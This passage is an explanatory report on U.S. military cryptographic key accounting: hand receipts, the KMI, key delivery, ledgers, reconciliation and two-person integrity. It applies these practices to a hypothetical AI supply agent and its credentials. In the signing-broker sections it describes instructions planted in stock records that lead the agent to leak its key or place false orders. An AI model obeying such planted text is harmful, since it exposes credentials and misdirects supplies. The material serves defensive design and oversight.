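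The U.S. Army's local element signs a hand receipt, and people with access to cryptographic information also sign a statement accepting their obligations. In an older Army sample briefing statement, the holder, user or witness promises to safeguard the material and to base access on clearance and need to know. The U.S. Navy warns that people who don't follow its COMSEC rules could face prosecution under the espionage laws.

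The Navy accepts electronic signatures on its access form if they meet legal requirements such as authenticity and non-repudiation, and it names certificates for national security systems as one way to meet them. A copy of the supply agent with a similar certificate could produce a mathematically valid signature, but nobody could prosecute the copy, demote it or stop its pay. One of the laws the Navy cites for electronic signatures, 15 U.S.C. 7001, allows for contracts made by an "electronic agent", but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. That law concerns commerce rather than military custody, but here too a person has to answer for a signature the program produces.

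The threat of prison is meant to make custodians careful, and it may be unnecessary for an agent that keeps credentials safer than a human custodian does. But investigators also use the custodian's signature to identify whom to question after a loss and whose conduct to examine. An agent can supply a log, and possibly an explanation, but relieving it of duty would not affect what its developers and operators do next, so a person with something to lose must answer for the key.

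The Department of the Army expects everyone responsible for protecting COMSEC material to recognise and report violations. Its list of reportable incidents includes tampering, improper storage, unauthorised access and unauthorised use of keys. The supply agent cannot see whether a safe has been left open, but it does not use one, and it might be better than a person at spotting violations that involve its own credentials. If the ordering system sent each copy of the agent a list of the orders placed under its name, the copy could compare the list with its own records at any hour and report any order it didn't place.

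An agent that has followed a planted instruction may not detect that anything is wrong, because the same model that misread the stock record would also have to check whether it had misread it. A clerk who has been tricked doesn't know it either, but the clerk works among colleagues who may notice. A separate monitoring program could do this for the agent. The agent therefore partly meets this requirement, and better engineering could improve on that.

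Of the three, only the signature would still exclude an agent if the technology improved. An agent could still help, because much of a custodian's work involves no final responsibility. The U.S. Navy lets commanders appoint COMSEC clerks to help with routine administration, though clerks may not use the machine that processes keys. Contractors may do a clerk's work under close supervision. An agent could prepare receipts or compare lists on similar terms, with the manager checking and signing the result.

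### Signing for the agent

If the agent cannot answer for its credential, a person has to, and the organisation could record this in two ways. It could still class each copy of the agent as a local element and record that copy as the holder. Or it could class the agent as equipment, like a radio, with a supply section as the local element that signs for the agent and loads its key.

Classing the agent as a local element would show exactly which copy had which credential. But a hand receipt also transfers responsibility for safeguarding the credential, and if the recipient is a program, the account manager has given up that responsibility and nobody has taken it on. Classing the agent as equipment avoids this gap, and the records can still show which copy had which credential because a device can have its own name and serial number. It also fits existing systems, since KMI has separate managers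 for registering people and devices, and the Defense Department already issues certificates to non-person entities.

A U.S. Navy rule about COMSEC equipment suggests how to build such an agent. The Navy requires people with access to cryptographic information to sign the access form, but it exempts end users of equipment from which nobody can extract the key. A copy of the supply agent that keeps an API key in a readable file is like equipment that does allow extraction, because the model could paste the key into a message. The organisation could instead have a separate program hold the API key and attach it to each approved request. The model could not reveal the key because it would never see it, which would make the agent much more like the exempt equipment.

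The obvious objection is that the supply agent, unlike equipment, chooses its actions, such as whether to order ten batteries or four hundred. A supply sergeant who signs for the agent as if it were a radio seems to be answering for thousands of decisions that nobody showed them. That looks unfair, and it may also be useless, because the threat of punishment cannot make the sergeant more careful about orders they never see.

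A sergeant who signs for a radio key is responsible for storing it properly, letting only authorised people use it and reporting its loss, but not for a foolish order that an officer gives over that radio. Similarly, if an AI agent ordered four hundred batteries, the supply sergeant would answer for the agent's credential, and the officer who approved the agent would answer for letting it place the order without review. Armed forces already work with military dogs, which make some decisions themselves but cannot sign for anything, and which have handlers.

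The reply works only if somebody takes responsibility for the orders. With a radio this happens automatically, because the person speaking is responsible for what they say. With an agent, the officer who approved it may have left, or may have approved a tool that drafts orders and not know that a later update lets it submit them. The organisation would have to name a successor when that officer left and seek fresh approval whenever the agent's permissions changed. The Navy's rule that a new commanding officer must sign new appointment letters within 60 days is a useful model for naming a successor. The sergeant also needs the means to do the job, including at least a way to stop all 200 copies at once.

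With those conditions, classing the agent as equipment is the better choice, but someone still has to be responsible for it at three in the morning, when the sergeant is asleep. The U.S. Navy already has an arrangement for this, because the radio rooms and similar work centres that use its keys typically work in watches, with each group of sailors taking over from the last. A watch supervisor in the supply organisation could sign for the agent in the same way. One signature would cover an eight-hour watch, during which the 200 copies would use 6,400 credentials.

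## Generating keys and delivering them to equipment

Once an account has its people and its number, it can hold keys. A key goes through many steps between the order and the radio, most of which keep it encrypted until it reaches the equipment that will use it. Suppose the net of thirty radios belongs to an Army division that needs a new traffic key, the key that encrypts what the radios send.

### Ordering and generating the key

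A network planner on the division's staff first works out which units will be in the net, what equipment they have and how long the mission will last. The account manager gives the planner a short title, the label everyone will use to handle and account for the key.

The Department of the Army requires written authority before an account generates a key locally, and the account manager may distribute the key only with the controlling authority's authorisation on file. A command that orders a local key becomes its controlling authority and must support every member of the net that uses it.

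NSA's central facilities, at Fort Meade and Finksburg in Maryland, can generate every type of key in current US use, including asymmetric keys. A unit's own account can generate traditional keys. Divisions may generate their own traffic keys with permission. The Army's manual is less clear about brigades. It reserves the generation of traffic keys for higher levels except in an emergency, but it also makes brigades responsible for generating keys for their companies.

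### The parts of the KMI

The account generates and orders keys through the KMI. NSA runs three core parts of this system. The product source node makes keys to order. The primary services node, or storefront, takes the orders, distributes the keys and tracks what happens to them. The central services node keeps a long-term archive for analysis. The fourth part, the client node, is the equipment at the customer's end.

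A full client node, or management client, is an ordinary personal computer connected to an advanced key processor, with a network encryptor, a printer and a bar code scanner. The computer handles the orders and records. The key processor generates traditional keys, encrypts and decrypts them, and logs its own activity. The key processor can work without the storefront, so the division can still generate keys if the connection fails. A simpler client node without a key processor can order keys and download encrypted ones, but it can't generate or decrypt any.

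People need physical items to use this equipment. Everyone who works in the KMI has one or more assigned roles, and most perform them with a hardware token, a USB device that encrypts data and makes and checks digital signatures. (These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens described earlier, which are pieces of text.) The key processor also needs a cryptographic ignition key, which an authorised operator inserts to unlock it. Each processor has at least two ignition keys, so an account can probably keep working if it loses one. Someone who steals only the processor can't unlock it, and removing its cover automatically erases the keys it holds.

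The account manager inserts the ignition key, selects the short title on the computer and has the processor generate the division's key.

### Wrapping the key and sending it

Because the company with the radios is fifty miles away, the key processor outputs the key in black form, encrypted under a transfer key that someone from the account has already loaded into the company's fill device. Each transfer key is unique to the account that made it, so anyone who intercepts the encrypted key can't decrypt it without a fill device from the same account.

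Software on the workstation writes two files to a removable disk. One contains the encrypted key, and the other lists the key's short title, edition and register number and the local element that should receive it. Staff take the disk to a planning workstation, convert the key file to another format, copy it to a second disk and take that disk to a computer on SIPRNET. A planner e-mails the file from there. Someone at the company loads the attachment into the fill device, then signs and returns a receipt. Copies of the file stay in the e-mail system and on the workstation, so the unit also needs a procedure for destroying them.

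Anyone who found a lost disk would still need the transfer key, but the Army classifies both the file and the disk as secret.

Transfer keys expire too, and a distant unit may not want to send its fill device back for a new one. The Army solves this by having the unit keep two fill devices whose transfer keys expire on different dates. The account can then send each replacement key electronically, presumably because one of the two devices always holds a current key that can decrypt it.

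The Defense Courier Division, part of US Transportation Command, can deliver physical keys. Its couriers run scheduled missions, and a unit that can't wait for the next one pays for a special trip. They also carry diplomatic pouches and nuclear command and control materials, but they don't accept cash, ammunition or anything that needs refrigeration.

### Loading and first use

Headquarters Marine Corps' *Key Management Infrastructure* lists two standard fill devices, the AN/PYQ-10 and the KIK-11. The Army calls the AN/PYQ-10 the Simple Key Loader. An operator connects the loader to the radio, and the loader decrypts the key and sends it to the radio. The key is usually red (unencrypted) during the transfer, and the Army warns operators not to attach any USB device to the loader during a red transfer.

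Many military radios hop rapidly between frequencies, so each one needs the hopping pattern, the net's identifier and the correct time as well as a key. The fill device records each load, and the account's staff can later copy that record to the account's workstation.

All thirty operators on the net switch to the new key on the date the controlling authority has set. Anyone who has loaded the wrong edition can no longer communicate with the others.

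### Sending the next key over the air or the network

Visiting thirty radios with a fill device is slow, and may be dangerous if some are near the enemy. Over-the-air rekeying delivers the next key over the radio net instead. It requires each radio to hold a key encryption key as well as its traffic key. The net control station tells the members over the secure link what is coming and when. Once they have prepared their radios, the station sends the new traffic key encrypted under the key encryption key, and tells everyone how and when to switch. A radio that is out of range at the time misses the key and has to rejoin the net by a separate procedure.

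Over-the-air transfer is similar, but it delivers a key without changing the one that protects the link. For example, one fill device can send a key to another through a secure telephone. If the sender transmits the whole database entry, the key's dates come with it. Otherwise the recipient types them in, and a typing error could make one radio change keys on the wrong day.

In over-the-network keying, the encryption equipment connects to the storefront or to an account's management client and receives its key directly, without a fill device. This works only with equipment built for it. Some equipment starts with a seed key, which it uses to contact the central facility and obtain an operational key. The Army considers this the most secure way to deliver a key.

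The supply agent would need something like over-the-network keying, because nobody could carry 19,200 credentials a day in a fill device. The helper process on each of the agent's machines already does much the same thing when it fetches a certificate from the identity server. Both methods depend on an earlier secret that arrived by another route. For the radio equipment, that secret is the seed key, and for the agent, it is the key the manufacturer built into the machine's security chip. The machine should therefore be delivered with the kind of care the Army gives to couriered keys. If someone swaps the machine on the way and an administrator registers the wrong chip, the server will issue valid credentials to the wrong computer.

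### How well the KMI has worked

The KMI was designed to replace the Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) and add web-based ordering and delivery over the network. The changeover has taken more than a decade. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational test and evaluation, has reported on it throughout and generally found that the key processor is sound but the support around it is weak.

In January 2012 the program officially breached its cost and schedule limits. It survived after the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff declared it essential to national security. From 9 July to 10 August that year, the Joint Interoperability Test Command tested the system with military and agency users at 17 sites. The key processor was more reliable than expected, and users thought the KMI was a major improvement on EKMS. But 5 percent of the hardware tokens failed, the help desk was unprepared,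 and moving accounts from EKMS caused long delays. DOT&E rated the system unsuitable for operations. It could not yet judge the system's security because a team acting as attackers still had to assess it.

Tokens failed even though the program had recently tested 120 of them for a combined 86,000 hours, through cycles of temperature and vibration. The program aimed to show, with 80 percent confidence, that tokens would average 10,000 hours between failures. At that average, about 2 percent of tokens would have failed during the five-week test if users had run them for eight hours each working day. DOT&E asked for further tests with repeated power cycles and insertions, which are normal for a USB device in an office.

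A second test ran from 14 January to 1 February 2013 at 13 sites and the central infrastructure. This time DOT&E found the system effective, suitable and secure. Tokens still failed because redesigned ones were not ready. Inadequate backup power at the storefront's building also contributed to outages. The department approved full production and deployment of this first version in June.

Later versions had more trouble. The program missed a July 2014 software release, and DOT&E reported a new target of January 2015. DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2* describes a June and July 2017 test that found the system fit for daily use but not for long-term support. The test left out new features that testers could try only on an emulator. Unplanned downtime in the training system also took up between several hours and several days of each two-week class.

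The next version had 15 high-priority defects when testers assessed it in October and November 2017, and its new features failed a full test between April and June 2018. According to DOT&E, one fault halted the planned move of NATO's accounts. After a retest in May and June 2019, DOT&E rated the system effective, suitable and secure. NSA, which by then had the authority to approve its own program, authorised full deployment that November.

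The 2019 result probably makes the KMI look somewhat better than it was. NSA temporarily added staff for the test, as it had for earlier ones, so testers had more support than users normally get. A year later, DOT&E still reported staff shortages and a help desk with high turnover and too little knowledge of the system. NSA also tried out new software on a copy of the KMI that differed from the live system, which makes it easier to miss a fault before release. DOT&E first raised the upkeep of that copy in 2017 and still recommended a fix in its fiscal year 2023 report.

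That report, DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*, describes Increment 3, the current round of work. Development began in July 2021, partly to prepare the KMI to take over the top two tiers of EKMS. After delays and a larger contract, NSA reset the schedule in September 2023. The new schedule has ten software releases instead of eight and places the decision on full deployment in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still covers the KMI.

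The supply agent's certificates would more likely come from the Defense Department's separate public key infrastructure. DOT&E's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2* rates that system operationally effective, including its component for non-person entities. Still, any system that issues credentials could have support problems like the KMI's, and an outage would affect the agent much sooner than it would affect a radio. A radio that already has this month's key keeps working through a power cut at the storefront, but all 200 copies of the agent lose their access within 15 minutes if the identity server goes down. A division can generate its own keys when it can't reach the storefront, and a local identity server could give the agent similar independence. That server would need reliable backup power and somebody on site who could repair it.

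### Moving to quantum-resistant algorithms

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the asymmetric algorithms now in use, so the KMI also has to change its cryptography. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) requires each of the department's systems to support algorithms designed to resist quantum computers by 31 December 2030 or be phased out. Each system must use these algorithms by 31 December 2031, though the department allows for exceptions. National security systems must support the algorithms in the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0.

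All of the department's high-assurance encryption devices depend on the KMI, and modernising "critical KMI" is one of the strategy's objectives. A new radio with quantum-resistant algorithms is of little use until something can supply it with suitable keys. Traditional (symmetric) keys are generally less vulnerable to quantum attack than asymmetric ones. The department won't accept pre-shared keys as a quantum-resistant solution in most commercial equipment, but it makes an exception for keys that the KMI supplies to high-assurance devices.

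The more immediate risk for the supply agent is to its data. An adversary could record the agent's encrypted traffic today and read the stock records when a quantum computer becomes available. The 15-minute certificates would be useless by then, but the key that signs them lasts much longer, and breaking it while it was still in use would be as damaging as stealing it.

### Keys that nobody can extract

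Most of these precautions protect a key that somebody could copy. Under the exception mentioned earlier, a key needs no additional accounting if a machine decrypts it and nobody can extract it from that machine in unencrypted form. The Army gives benign fill equipment as an example. As DOT&E describes benign fill, only the device that wraps the key and the unit that will use it have the wrapping key, so anything that carries the wrapped key between them, including a fill device, can't decrypt it.

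The rule makes sense because key accounting is largely a way to track who might have a copy. If a key can't leave a radio, it is enough to know where the radio is. The equipment still needs strict control, and the Army tracks each advanced key processor by serial number.

No published policy appears to extend this rule to software credentials, but the same reasoning applies to them. Whether the supply agent could benefit depends on where its secret is kept.

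The simplest option is to paste the credential into the agent's working text, the running record of instructions, data and earlier steps that the language model reads before producing the next step. The model then copies the credential into each request it writes. Agent software commonly sends the whole working text to the model at every step. At the rate estimated earlier, the agent uses each credential about 77 times in 15 minutes, so the software could send the secret to the model's server dozens of times. The secret may also end up in the server's logs, in a transcript that a developer opens to find a fault, or in a summary for another agent. Someone could plant an instruction in a stock record telling the model to put the credential in the remarks field of an order, where any depot clerk could read it. As with a red key written into ordinary correspondence, no account manager could say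 how many copies existed.

The alternative is the separate program suggested earlier, a broker that keeps the secret away from the model. The broker can use a private key instead of an API key. It checks each order against its rules, has it signed and sends it to the ordering system, and the model sees only the reply. The broker can hold the private key in memory, but it is better to keep the key in a security chip or dedicated signing device that makes the signature internally and never releases the key. The 200 copies would need about 17 signatures a second, which a dedicated device can easily manage.

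Only the hardware version comes close to meeting the Army's condition. The model can't reach a key in the broker's memory, but an intruder who controls the machine can probably read it. The same applies to the certificates described earlier if the agent's own program holds the private key, even though the key never leaves the machine in normal use.

Someone would also have to verify that the hardware doesn't release the key. NSA does this by certifying high-assurance military devices, and the Department of War describes NSA as assuming the risk when people use a device according to its security instructions. A commercial signing broker might have no comparable approval, so an account manager shouldn't stop accounting for the broker's keys just because the vendor says they are safe.

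### What a signing broker does and does not prevent

With the key in hardware, a thief who copies the agent's files might get the working text, the logs and a list of past orders, but could not sign a new order from another computer. Proof of possession, as in DPoP, works best with a hardware key, because it does not protect against a thief who can copy the private key along with the token.

A hardware key doesn't stop the agent from requesting a signature on a harmful order. Suppose someone plants a stock record showing an urgent shortage at a depot that has plenty of batteries, and the model orders 400 more. The request comes from a genuine copy of the agent through the proper channel, so the broker has it signed, and the batteries go to the wrong place even though the key is safe. As with DPoP, an intruder who takes over the agent's program can also get orders signed without learning the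 key. Similarly, an enemy who captures a radio may be unable to extract its key but can still talk on the net until everyone else changes to a new key.

The broker can limit the damage because it can read each order before requesting a signature, whereas a security chip signs whatever data it receives. The broker might refuse any order for more than 50 batteries. But if the planted record reaches all 200 copies and each orders 50, they will order 10,000 batteries without exceeding the limit. The broker therefore needs to track the total across all copies as well as the size of each order. Even then, a false order for an ordinary quantity to an ordinary depot would probably pass both checks.

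Like the key processor with its ignition key, the broker could require a hardware token, held by the supply section's watch supervisor, and stop signing when the supervisor removes it. If every order had to go through that broker, the supervisor could stop all 200 copies without working out which one had gone wrong. In practice the supervisor would probably leave the token in for the whole watch, so this control would stop bad orders only after somebody had noticed a problem.

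## Recording who holds what

Several people have handled the new key by the time it reaches the company's radios, and the account manager needs a record of who is responsible for it now. In the armed forces, each COMSEC account keeps a list of what it holds, and a central office of record keeps its own list for the same account. The account and the office compare their lists at fixed times.

### Titles, serial numbers and legend codes

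An item's short title is a string of letters and digits that identifies its type. In the U.S. Navy's example, USKAT D 2333 BC 18, the short title is USKAT D 2333, the edition is BC and the serial number is 18. Two ships' copies of the same key tape have the same short title and edition but different serial numbers, so anyone who finds a stray tape can work out which ship lost it.

Most electronic keys have no serial number. The Navy's software can give them an accounting number of zero, and only a key that the software may move once and never copy has a real one. A serial number would do little to distinguish copies of a key, because a machine can duplicate the number along with the key.

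The agency that produces an item also gives it one of five accounting legend codes. The code sets the minimum record people must keep of the item.

| Code | Type of material | Minimum record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | The central office tracks each item by serial number from production to destruction |
| 2 | Physical | The central office tracks the quantity from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical | After first receipt, the account tracks the item locally, by quantity |
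| 6 | Electronic key | The central office tracks the key from generation to destruction |
| 7 | Electronic key | The account that generated the key tracks it locally |

The code sets how people account for an item. It doesn't depend on the item's classification, which governs storage and handling, so some unclassified items have code 1.

The Department of the Army doesn't let its units generate code 6 keys, although their equipment can. The key the division made for its thirty radios therefore has code 7, and the central office of record has no entry for it.

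One serial number can also cover many keys. Key tape comes in canisters, and a US canister marked AA contains 31 different keys, each good for one day. The central office tracks the canister, and the US Navy has the unit keep a local record of each day's segment of tape.

### The SF 153

Standard Form 153, the COMSEC Material Report, documents changes to the list. It covers transfers, receipts, inventories and several other events. A generation report starts the record of a new electronic key. A possession report adds an item that arrived without proper papers or that somebody found after the account wrote it off. A relief from accountability report removes an item that has no record of transfer or destruction. Navy managers need permission before they submit this last type, presumably because someone could use it to hide a theft.

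The U.S. Navy's software numbers the reports in sequence, so a gap shows that one is missing. At the end of each year the manager draws a line under the last entry in the log, notes that the account used no further numbers that year, and signs it. This makes it harder to add a backdated transaction later. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements*, an old instruction that replaced a 1994 edition, bans correction fluid and correction tape on records that affect control of the material.

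### Transfers and hand receipts

An item can leave the manager's safe by transfer or on a hand receipt. A transfer moves the item to another account, and the central office moves its entry to that account too. The controlling authority normally has to approve a key's transfer. In the U.S. Navy, the sender puts a form, the SF 153, in the package and sends electronic copies to the receiving account and the central office. Two people open the package, check the wrapping for tampering and compare the contents with the form. The receiving account then has three business days to send a receipt, and the sender stays accountable for the item until it does.

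If no receipt comes, the sender sends reminders 30, 40 and 50 days after shipment. A sender who has heard nothing 60 days after the first reminder must report a COMSEC incident. A key could therefore be missing for three months before anyone had to report it. By then many monthly keys would have gone out of use, but anyone holding them could still decrypt recorded messages.

A hand receipt lets a local element hold an item that stays on the account's list. The Department of the Army requires the manager to first confirm that the recipient is eligible. The recipient then compares the material with the SF 153, checks that an unsealed document has all its pages or that the fill device holds every listed key, corrects any errors, and signs. The manager keeps the original and gives the recipient a copy. Army accounts may not issue hand receipts to each other, but one account's manager may sign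 for another account's material as an individual.

When an item goes missing, the central office asks the new account about it if the item was transferred, but asks the original manager if it was issued on a hand receipt. The manager then has to find the signature in a local file. The U.S. Navy warns that this file is the only documentation of what the account has issued locally, and treats a failure to keep hand receipts as a reportable incident.

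The Department of the Army requires the manager to write new hand receipts every two years for the local elements to sign. Few traffic keys last that long, so the renewal probably matters most for equipment and manuals, where a signature can easily outlast the signer's time in the job. In the U.S. Navy, when a signer transfers, retires or is away for more than 30 days, the manager records the item as returned and reissues it to somebody else. The commanding officer may extend the 30 days to 60.

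### Inventories and reconciliation

Army account managers inventory items with codes 1, 2 and 6 every six months and reconcile the result with the central office, according to the Department of the Army. They inventory codes 4 and 7 once a year and whenever the account manager changes. The U.S. Navy is stricter and inventories all five codes twice a year, though it reports only codes 1, 2 and 6 to the central office. It also requires an inventory when a new commanding officer or account manager takes over. A departing manager remains responsible for everything on the account until the central office has reconciled that inventory.

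The Navy's six-monthly inventory includes two checks. The first compares the account's list of items with the central office's, and the account has 30 days to send its list after the central office requests it. In the second, people look for the items in the safe and the work centres. Managers should send the list without waiting for the second check.

After the first check, the central system returns a list of differences. An item is "short" if it is on the central office's list for the account but the account doesn't have it, and "excess" if the account has it but it isn't on that list. The manager has 90 days from the original request to resolve each difference or document it to the central office. If the manager misses the deadline, the Navy records a violation and names the command in a message that lists delinquent accounts.

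An imaginary ship receives its request on 10 January. Its account has three canisters of the same key tape, with code 1, and four copies of a manual, with code 2.

| Item | Central office's list | Ship's list | Found aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canister, serial 41 | On hand | On hand | In the safe |
| Canister, serial 42 | On hand | On hand | In the radio room, under a hand receipt |
| Canister, serial 43 | On hand | Sent to another ship on 15 December | No |
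| Manuals | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Canister 43 comes back as short, and the ship's manager has to act first. According to the U.S. Navy's guidance, the likely cause is a transfer or destruction report that never reached the central office. The manager compares the two lists of transaction numbers, finds the December transfer missing from the central office's list, and resends the report. The central office now lists the canister as in transit to the second ship. In most cases, the second ship would then send its overdue receipt, which would resolve the discrepancy. This time, the second ship's manager replies that the package never arrived.

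A clerical error has uncovered a real loss. The first ship is still accountable because it never got a receipt. If nobody can find the canister, the ship's manager reports a COMSEC incident, and the controlling authority decides whether every station that shares the key must change it. The manager then needs permission to submit a relief from accountability report and take canister 43 off the list. The deadline for resolving or documenting the difference is 10 April.

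If the sender had recorded nothing, both lists would have shown canister 43 on hand, and comparing them would have found no difference. Only the people looking in the safe would have noticed that the canister was missing. The records for the manuals have a different weakness, because they show only how many copies there are. If somebody swapped one copy for an identical one from another ship, the count would still be four.

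### What the ledger proves

A reconciled ledger shows where each registered item should be and who last accepted responsibility for it, so an investigator knows whom to ask first. It is weaker evidence that the item is there. U.S. Navy managers are not allowed to open sealed packages of key just to check the contents. When an encryption component is built into a larger piece of equipment, they assume it is present if the equipment works. For the inventory at a change of command, they check electronic keys against the accountable items summary in the account's own software, so a false entry in that software could easily go undetected.

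Some entries are based on trust. The old U.S. Air Force instruction had a procedure called "presumed destruction" for the crews of visiting and special-purpose aircraft, who were unlikely to return their paperwork. When they collected their keys, they signed a receipt stating that they understood the rules for protecting and destroying the keys. The issuing officer filed the receipt with the destruction certificates, although nobody had reported destroying the keys.

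The ledger provides no evidence of whether a key has been copied. If someone photographs a key tape and puts it back, every entry remains correct. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, did this for years while selling keys to the Soviet Union.

The use of a copied agent credential is easier to detect than the use of a copied radio key. The thief has to present the credential to a server, which can record when and from where it was used, whereas an adversary with a copied radio key can listen without transmitting and leave no trace.

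### Counting the supply agent's credentials

Each copy of the supply agent would use 96 credentials a day. Together, the copies would use 19,200 a day, or about 3.5 million between two six-monthly inventories. A clerk who took ten seconds to check each one against a list would need almost 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

Hiring more clerks wouldn't help, because all but 200 of the credentials would have expired by the day of the inventory. The military paperwork is also too slow. A Navy account has three business days to acknowledge a package, and each copy of the agent would use at least 288 credentials in that time.

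But the signing keys that produce the credentials do last long enough to count, and so do the registered identities of the 200 copies. The rest could be treated like a canister of key tape, where the central office tracks the container and leaves the daily segments to the unit. Military accounting therefore already records the same material at different levels of detail. A similar scheme for the supply agent could have three tiers.

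| Tier | What it covers | How to account for it | Mistakes it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signing keys and agent identities | By serial number, against a list in an outside office | A missing backup of a signing key; an unapproved extra copy of the agent; an identity that nobody is responsible for |
| 2 | One day's credentials for one copy | By quantity, every day | A copy that draws too many credentials; credentials issued to a copy that was switched off |
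| 3 | Each single credential | In automatic local logs | One credential in use on two machines; an order under a credential that the server never issued |

### Serial numbers for issuing keys and identities

The first tier resembles code 1. The supply agent depends on two signing keys, one at the identity server for certificates and one at the authorisation server for tokens. These keys, a backup of each and the 200 identities make a list of 204 lines. The U.S. Navy considers an account large if it has at least 500 lines, so one manager and an alternate could probably look after this list alongside other work. If a signing key is in hardware that never releases it, they only need to account for the hardware.

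Each copy needs its own number, from 1 to 200. If copy 57 crashes, its replacement should take number 57, or the list will fill up with programs that ran only briefly. The supply section can sign one hand receipt for all 200 identities. Two years is too long to wait before renewing it, because the staff, the model and the agent's permissions may all have changed by then. The Navy lets an inventory signed every six months replace the earlier hand receipts, and the same arrangement would suit the agent.

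This tier would catch the administrator who secretly started a 201st copy on a laptop, provided the outside office got the figure of 200 from the officer who approved the agent. If the office took its figure from the identity server, it would get 201 and find nothing wrong. This tier would also miss an administrator who shut down copy 57 and ran a substitute under its number.

### Quantities for batches

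The second tier is modeled on Code 2, and a batch is one copy's credentials for one day. At 200 batches a day, or about 36,500 in six months, a program has to do the counting and refer only exceptions to a person.

The secret laptop would add 96 credentials a day and bring the total to 19,296. But if copy 57 were out of service that day, the total would be the usual 19,200. A count for each identity would still show that copy 57 drew none and that an unknown copy drew 96.

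These counts would be less exact than a count of manuals in a safe. A copy that crashes and restarts twice in a day may draw 98 credentials for legitimate reasons, so the program needs a record of restarts from the machines. Even with that record, the theft of one extra credential a day might look like an ordinary fault.

### Local logs for single credentials

The third tier, like code 7, keeps its records where the credentials originate. The identity server logs each credential's serial number, the copy that received it, the machine, and the times of issue and expiry. At 500 bytes each, six months of entries would take up less than two gigabytes.

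A program then compares this log with those of the stock database and the ordering system. A credential that the server issued but the ordering system never saw is harmless, since that copy may have had nothing to order for 15 minutes. But if the ordering system accepted a credential that the server never issued, it is an emergency, because somebody may have stolen the signing key and begun forging credentials. The Navy would call such a credential an excess item.

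The log can mark each credential as finished when its 15 minutes are up. This is a presumption, like the one the U.S. Air Force made about its aircrews, but it is safer because the ordering system rejects an expired credential whatever its holder has done with it, as long as the system's clock is right.

### What reconciliation adds to logging

The third tier's records can fairly be described as logging, which identity servers already do. Reconciliation goes further by comparing records that different people keep and making somebody explain the discrepancies. A log records only what one system did, so if a thief uses a stolen signing key to forge credentials on another computer, the identity server's log will be complete and accurate but contain no sign of the forgeries.

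In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created hundreds of false ones. The company discovered the break-in and revoked many of them, but missed one for Google's sites. It came to light weeks later, when a user in Iran reported that Chrome had rejected it. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to sign for Google, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Chrome and Safari now generally require issuers to record new website certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request.

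A second record also makes tampering harder. The administrator with the laptop could delete entries from the identity server's log, but would then have to alter the outside office's list and the ordering system's logs too. This protection disappears if one person can edit all of these records, or if the outside office just downloads the server's list twice a year and signs it. The officer who approves the agent should therefore send each approval directly to the outside office.

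A well-run security team may already collect logs on a separate machine, check its registry of agents as the Australian guidance recommends, and compare the credentials issued with those presented. The military model would add fairly little to that team's techniques, but it would add an outside office with its own list and a named manager who has to account for every difference between that list and the team's records by a fixed date. Without that duty, an alert about an extra copy of a credential can sit unread for months.

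The Navy's 90 days would be far too long here, because the agent would use another 1.7 million credentials in that time. A program could compare the first tier's 204 lines every day, and the watch supervisor could be required to explain any difference in the other two tiers before the watch ends. People would still need the six-monthly inventory to check that the signing hardware is where it should be and that each identity still has someone responsible for it.

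A bad order placed under a valid credential would pass all these checks, and would more likely show up in the depot's stock count.

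## Requiring two people for top secret keys

An account's records show who signed for a key, but not whether that person copied it. For top secret keys, the US armed forces try to prevent copying by never leaving anyone alone with the key, a precaution that is largely a response to John Walker's spying. The Department of the Army calls these keys a high-priority target for foreign intelligence services.

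### Two-person integrity and no-lone zones

The main rule is two-person integrity, a system of storage and handling that prevents anyone from accessing a key alone. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised security procedures in the task at hand. The U.S. Navy also requires them to keep each other and the key in constant view whenever anyone handles it.

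NIST's glossary entry *no-lone zone (NLZ)*, taken from CNSS's 2022 edition, defines a no-lone zone as an area, room or space that, when staffed, must contain at least two suitably cleared people who stay within sight of each other. Two technicians at opposite ends of a room meet this requirement, even if neither can see what the other is typing. If one of them takes a top secret key tape out of the safe, two-person integrity requires the other to come over and watch. The Army requires both no-lone zones and two-person integrity for top secret keys. The old U.S. Air Force instruction used no-lone zones around equipment with a top secret key tape installed, but always required two-person integrity for loading the key.

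In the military, two-person control is a separate set of rules from two-person integrity. It applies to nuclear authentication material, such as the sealed authenticators that let a crew check whether a nuclear order is genuine. NIST's *two-person control*, another CNSS glossary entry, requires at least two people to keep the material under continuous surveillance and control. The Navy's key manual leaves this material to an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Navy's central office of record is not allowed to tell a unit how to dispose of it. The Air Force instruction also excluded it, along with material for permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

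Civilian writers use the term more loosely. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, applies it to bank vaults and airliner cockpits as well as missiles. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, which reproduces part of NIST's catalogue of security controls, uses it as another name for dual authorization, where a computer carries out a command only after two people approve it.

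### Receipt, storage, issue and use

When a courier brings a ship a canister of top secret key tape, two people collect it and stay with it until it is in a safe. While the package is sealed, any suitably cleared sailor can accompany the account manager, but only people authorized in writing to access COMSEC material may open it. The Air Force instruction let one person carry a key around a base in NSA's tamper-evident packaging, as long as a second person inspected the packaging on arrival.

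The safe has a lock with two combinations. The manager knows one and an alternate knows the other, and the U.S. Navy doesn't allow anyone to know, change or test both. The ship changes the combinations at least every two years, and normally when someone who knows one leaves. Once the safe is open, a cleared clerk with access to the material can take the place of either the manager or the alternate.

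For emergencies, the ship keeps a copy of each combination, wrapped in foil in its own sealed envelope. Both envelopes may be in the same single-lock safe, so one person with access to that safe could learn both combinations. The broken seals should be noticed at the next monthly inspection, but by then that person may have had the key for weeks.

When the radio room needs a top secret key, two people sign for it. In the Army, both sign the SF 153, one as a cleared witness. With electronic keys, the equipment can enforce the two-person rule. On the equipment the Navy's manual covers, one operator may generate a top secret key, but the key processor requires two people with the right privileges to output it unencrypted.

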